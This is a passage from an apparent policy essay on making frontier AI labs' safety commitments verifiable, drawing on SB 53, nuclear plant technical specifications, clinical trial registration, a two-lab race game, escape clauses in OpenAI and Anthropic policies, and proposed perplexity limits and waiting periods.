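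OpenAI has also proposed a federal law that would adopt the recent state laws and bar states from adding more, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's evaluator of frontier models. Unlike Apollo, a government evaluator doesn't depend on a company's invitation. But if Congress copied SB 53 without adding minimum standards, states could no longer add them. Gallagher points out that the White House's March 2026 recommendations went further, calling for an end to state AI laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

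Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more intrusive rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. These rules would take the final decision away from the people who profit from a release. Anyone with the company's records could check a 90-day wait, but legislators would first have to define "much stronger". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. That risk is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to draft the definitions.

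A smaller reform would require notice before a company weakens a commitment. SB 53 lets the company publish the change up to 30 days afterwards. By contrast, US electricity companies must normally give 60 days' notice before changing their wholesale rates, and the federal regulator can suspend the change for up to five months. A similar rule for AI would remove much of the benefit of rewriting a promise just before the company has to keep it. Legislators could exempt changes that only add protection, so that a company could fix a dangerous gap immediately.

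The law could also reward precision by lowering penalties for a company that had set a measurable threshold, reported its own breach within days and stopped the activity. A company that had promised only "appropriate" measures would not qualify. The US Environmental Protection Agency runs a comparable scheme. It can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days.

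Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages companies to make specific statements. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies more protection from lawsuits over honest forecasts. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) compared technology and drug companies before and after the change. More of the companies published sales and earnings forecasts afterwards, and those that did published more of them. The technology boom may have contributed to the increase, and the study had no comparable group outside the law to rule this out. Legal protection also works as an incentive only if companies fear the penalty being waived, and the penalties under SB 53 are small.

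### Reactors that must shut down within hours

US nuclear plants already operate under if-then commitments. Their licences contain technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working and what the operator must do if it isn't. The table shows the rule for a backup diesel generator, taken from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard template for one common type of reactor. The generators power the cooling pumps if the plant loses outside electricity.

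| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | One of the two required generators is out of service |
| Measurement | Operators start each generator and run it under load every 31 days |
| Response | Repair it or shut down the reactor |
| Deadline | 72 hours to repair; after that, 6 hours to stop the chain reaction and 36 hours to cool the reactor down |
| Observer | Government inspectors based at the plant; the operator must also report a required shutdown within four hours of starting it |
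| Amendment | The operator needs the commission's approval, after public notice |
| Consequence | Fines or orders, up to the loss of the licence |

The trigger concerns a safeguard, which is much easier to observe than an impending meltdown. AI companies could make similar promises without first settling how dangerous a model is. For example, a company could promise to cut off any service that had run without its weapons classifiers for 24 hours. Under that rule, Anthropic would have been in breach on the second day of its eleven-month classifier gap, though someone would still have had to check whether the classifiers were on. OpenAI's automatic pause after an unanswered alert has the same form.

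AI companies could set such numbers even though the field is young. Engineers originally set many of the repair times by judgement, and only later refined them with calculations of risk. AI companies would have more trouble copying the rest of the system. A reactor operator can't run the plant without a licence, choose its inspectors, or rewrite the limit when a generator fails, but a frontier developer can do the equivalent of all three. Shutting down also works less well for AI once a company has published a model's weights, because it can't recall the copies.

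Even this system has yielded to commercial pressure. In late 2001 the commission's staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the commission let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general found that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision to allow the delay. The plant's licence banned the kind of leak that caused the hole, but inspectors had not established that there was one.

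### Registering the test before running it

Before trial registration, medical researchers could measure twenty outcomes and emphasise whichever one had improved, much as a company could choose its threshold after seeing a model's score. Registration makes researchers name the main outcome publicly before they have results.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, when researchers began registering these trials in a public database, only 2 (8 percent) did.

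Registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary care for heart disease had also improved, which made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, and a comparison over time can't separate the two causes. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have been about the same as before.

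Clinical trial registration became common largely because researchers wanted to publish in journals that required it. From 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. The number of trials registered in the main US database rose from about 13,000 to 23,000 between May and October 2005.

A 2007 US law required many clinical trials to report their results within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only 41 percent of the trials covered had done so on time. The government could have fined the rest more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. Journals were also careless about enforcing their own standards. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials published in five top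 journals with the trials' registered plans and found 354 planned outcomes missing and 357 new ones added without explanation.

AI companies could register their evaluations with little effort. Before testing a model, a company would publish the test, the pass mark, the number of attempts and the methods for drawing out the model's abilities. If the questions had to stay secret, it could give them to an outside body and publish only a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. If xAI had registered its version of MASK this way, outsiders could have found out what it had modified.

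AI has no gatekeeper like the medical journals, because companies publish their own system cards and don't need an editor's approval to sell a model. Large customers, including governments, could fill that role by refusing to buy models without registered tests. A law could also require registration before release. Whoever enforces registration will need to compare the results with the plans. The medical registry let readers see when a trial reported different outcomes from the ones it had registered, but checking for this was left to a few volunteers.

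## Can a company make its commitment depend on what its rivals do?

Yes, and outsiders can still test the commitment if they can check the condition about rivals. They mostly can't do this with the clauses companies have written so far, because each company judges for itself what its rivals' conduct means for its own duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed limits that would bind several developers at once, which would reduce the need for such clauses. But both proposals still lack details that outsiders would need to prove a breach.

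### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to pause or race. The table shows what one lab gains from each outcome, in invented units:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

Both labs do best if both pause, but a lab that pauses alone gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pausing is the better choice only if:

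4p > p + 2, so p > 2/3

A lab that sincerely prefers a joint pause will therefore still race if it thinks its rival is only 60 percent likely to pause. This is why competition discourages a company from making a precise promise alone. The promise exposes the company to the worst outcome, and precise wording makes it harder to back out quietly.

More rivals make the problem worse. If a lab has five rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to pause, the chance that all five pause is only 59 percent.

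Suppose that racing while the rival pauses is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. The expected value of racing is then 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from pausing even if the rival is certain to pause. Trust alone therefore can't sustain a joint pause, which will hold only if racing carries a penalty of at least 1. With a penalty of exactly 1, a company that is sure its rival will pause does equally well by racing or pausing. With a penalty of 1.5, pausing is better if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to pause, and with a penalty above 2, pausing is better whatever the rival does. California's maximum fine for breaking SB 53 is probably worth far less than 1 on this scale.

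AI executives talk as if they were in the first game. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), they increasingly see a race they can't safely slow alone. But in both games a lab benefits if its rival pauses, so it has a reason to praise joint restraint even if it plans to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann made a similar point about such promises in 1990. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as OpenAI's pause in September, are better evidence of a lab's intentions.

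An escape clause can make a promise to pause less risky. If a lab can spot a racing rival early and resume work, its payoff from pausing alone might rise from 0 to 1. In the first game, the lab would then need only a one-half chance that its rival will pause, instead of two-thirds, to justify pausing itself. But if the lab can invoke the clause on suspicion alone, its rival has less reason to expect it to pause. The clause therefore works best when both labs can tell whether it applies.

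### Escape clauses in use

A company that adopted Karnofsky's escape clause as he worded it would have to judge how careful its rival was and how close that rival was to overtaking it. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception. The company could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

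The clauses now in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover much more ordinary competition:

| Question | OpenAI's marginal-risk section | Anthropic's appendix on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| What does a rival's conduct change? | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable ones | Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong protections that it doesn't yet match |
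| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic |
| On what evidence? | It must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done | "Clear" or "strong" evidence, with best judgement where information is lacking |
| What could outsiders contest? | Whether OpenAI announced the change and kept stronger safeguards than the rival | Mainly the comparisons with rivals that Anthropic publishes in its Risk Reports |

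OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has acted, so a fear of being overtaken isn't enough. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is. Outsiders could test whether OpenAI was more protective if both companies published comparable results, but that condition is easy to meet. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of forbidden requests and a rival's stopped 60 percent, OpenAI could drop to 61 percent and still be more protective. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) in response to the 2025 framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

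Anthropic's appendix reverses the burden of proof in OpenAI's promise. OpenAI stays bound until it confirms that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic must delay only once it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. If the evidence is unclear, only OpenAI is bound. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so.

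The appendix leaves out the situation that now seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and the condition that all of them have strong protections fails because of a single careless rival. In a third scenario, where a rival adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

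It is also unclear whether the two delay clauses apply yet. They cover models that pass Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In November the company said it had met that threshold, but it did not say that any single model had.

If every company adopted Anthropic's approach, they could all keep their promises and still race, because each would be waiting for strong evidence that the others were already being careful. But if Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish, subject to redactions, a comparison with its competitors and an account of what it did to warn the public and seek regulation.

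The 1987 arms control treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles offers a stricter model. The United States or the Soviet Union could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it had to give six months' notice and state what the events were. An AI company could similarly promise to stay paused until 30 days after a named outside body confirmed that a rival had crossed the same threshold without safeguards. The delay would give the rival time to stop, and everyone could see whether the company had resumed too early.

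### Calls for a shared limit

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. It cited missile treaties as a loose model and said the leading labs would have to take part, according to Scientific American.

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories. Employees can't bind their employers, but the letter showed that many people building the technology wanted a way to slow it down together.

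In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar argument in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. Both companies followed with more specific proposals in November.

### OpenAI's yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the technical case for a shared measurement on 22 November (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of one), assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The calculation uses the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

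loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A better model has a lower loss. OpenAI measures loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, using internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, models with those losses typically give the correct token a probability of 37 and 47 percent, respectively.

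Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50 percent. He doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. This uncertainty is the best argument for using perplexity as a trigger, because a company could stop at an agreed number without first identifying the danger.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

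Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a broader proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. Under their proposal, limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. But as Constantin points out, they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

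### What perplexity leaves out

Pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's loss curve and a comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference in scores came from later training. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's warning that if labs capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

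The scores also aren't comparable between companies. Each lab tests on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one lab divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. If labs had to stop when their loss per token fell below 0.70, only the second lab would have to stop.

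Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. The labs would also need a common test passage that none of them had trained on. An outside evaluator could keep the passage secret and run the test inside each company. Kaplan's reply supported embedded evaluators, but neither of OpenAI's essays mentions them.

Other reactions were mixed. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Labs could therefore use perplexity to decide when to stop, but they couldn't use it to determine whether they had stopped in time. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a measurement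 artifact, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it for internal AI research. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, but it would not limit how capable a model may be.

| Part | OpenAI's shared limit | Amodei's waiting period |
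|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Open: no first limit | Partly open: how new or strong a model must be |
| Measurement | Perplexity and unnamed others; no common test | Easy for the wait, harder for the model's strength |
| Response | Precise in form: don't cross the limit | Mostly precise: don't use the model to improve future ones |
| Deadline | Until labs reach a monitoring milestone they have yet to define | 60 to 90 days, so nearly precise |
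| Observer | Open | Outside evaluators inside the company, under another of his principles |
| Amendment | Limits may loosen; no procedure | Legislators would change the law |
| Consequence | Open | The law would have to set a penalty |

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version by itself as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future AI more capable (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Someone with access to the company's logs could check this, but the commitment needs to define when the 14 days begin, because training can continue in stages, and which research it covers, because some safety research also makes models more capable.

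The gap between 14 and 60 days fits the two-lab game, in which a company can give up less on its own than it could under a rule that also bound its rivals. Anthropic is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected either step to cost it much.

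The benefit may also be small. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had argued for in September. They are short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. That reason is plausible, although the estimates depend on one model of a process nobody has observed. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Anthropic's pledge to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near a cliff hidden by fog.

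### Would a joint pause be legal?

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement not to build better models resembles an agreement to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify the ban by assuming that competition itself was harmful.

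Antitrust law is a bigger problem for OpenAI's limits, which labs would agree among themselves, than for Amodei's waiting period, which would be a legal requirement. A company also faces less antitrust risk if it writes its own escape clause without consulting its rivals. Labs that want a voluntary agreement could ask the government for protection. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor some agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. US officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

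### Labs outside the agreement

A joint pause also becomes less attractive if a lab outside the agreement can keep going. The members could probably wait for as long as their lead over the nearest outsider lasts, but after that they would be in the same position as a lab that pauses alone. Their lead might be long enough for a 60-day wait, but it would not be long enough for a pause of several years.

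Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He concludes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

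An agreement with China would need stronger verification than one between American companies. Inspectors could count missiles, but they can't tell from outside a data centre how well a model predicts text or whether it is doing AI research.

### Who benefits from the rules?

Critics have accused the largest companies of seeking rules that protect their own position. That charge only partly fits the two proposals. A fixed limit on capability would stop the leaders first and let weaker rivals catch up, and a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also mostly slow the leaders. Smaller companies have more to fear from the cost of compliance and from rules they had no part in writing.

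In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies agreed at a White House meeting to a voluntary arrangement that lets the government review frontier models. Neither the government nor the companies published its terms, and smaller labs were unhappy, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A secret rule cannot work as a shared trigger, because a lab outside the agreement can't know what its rivals have promised.

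The September White House pact was public, but it is voluntary and gives companies little added reason not to race. Axios summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). However, the companies did agree to establish safety standards, and Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could help them do so.
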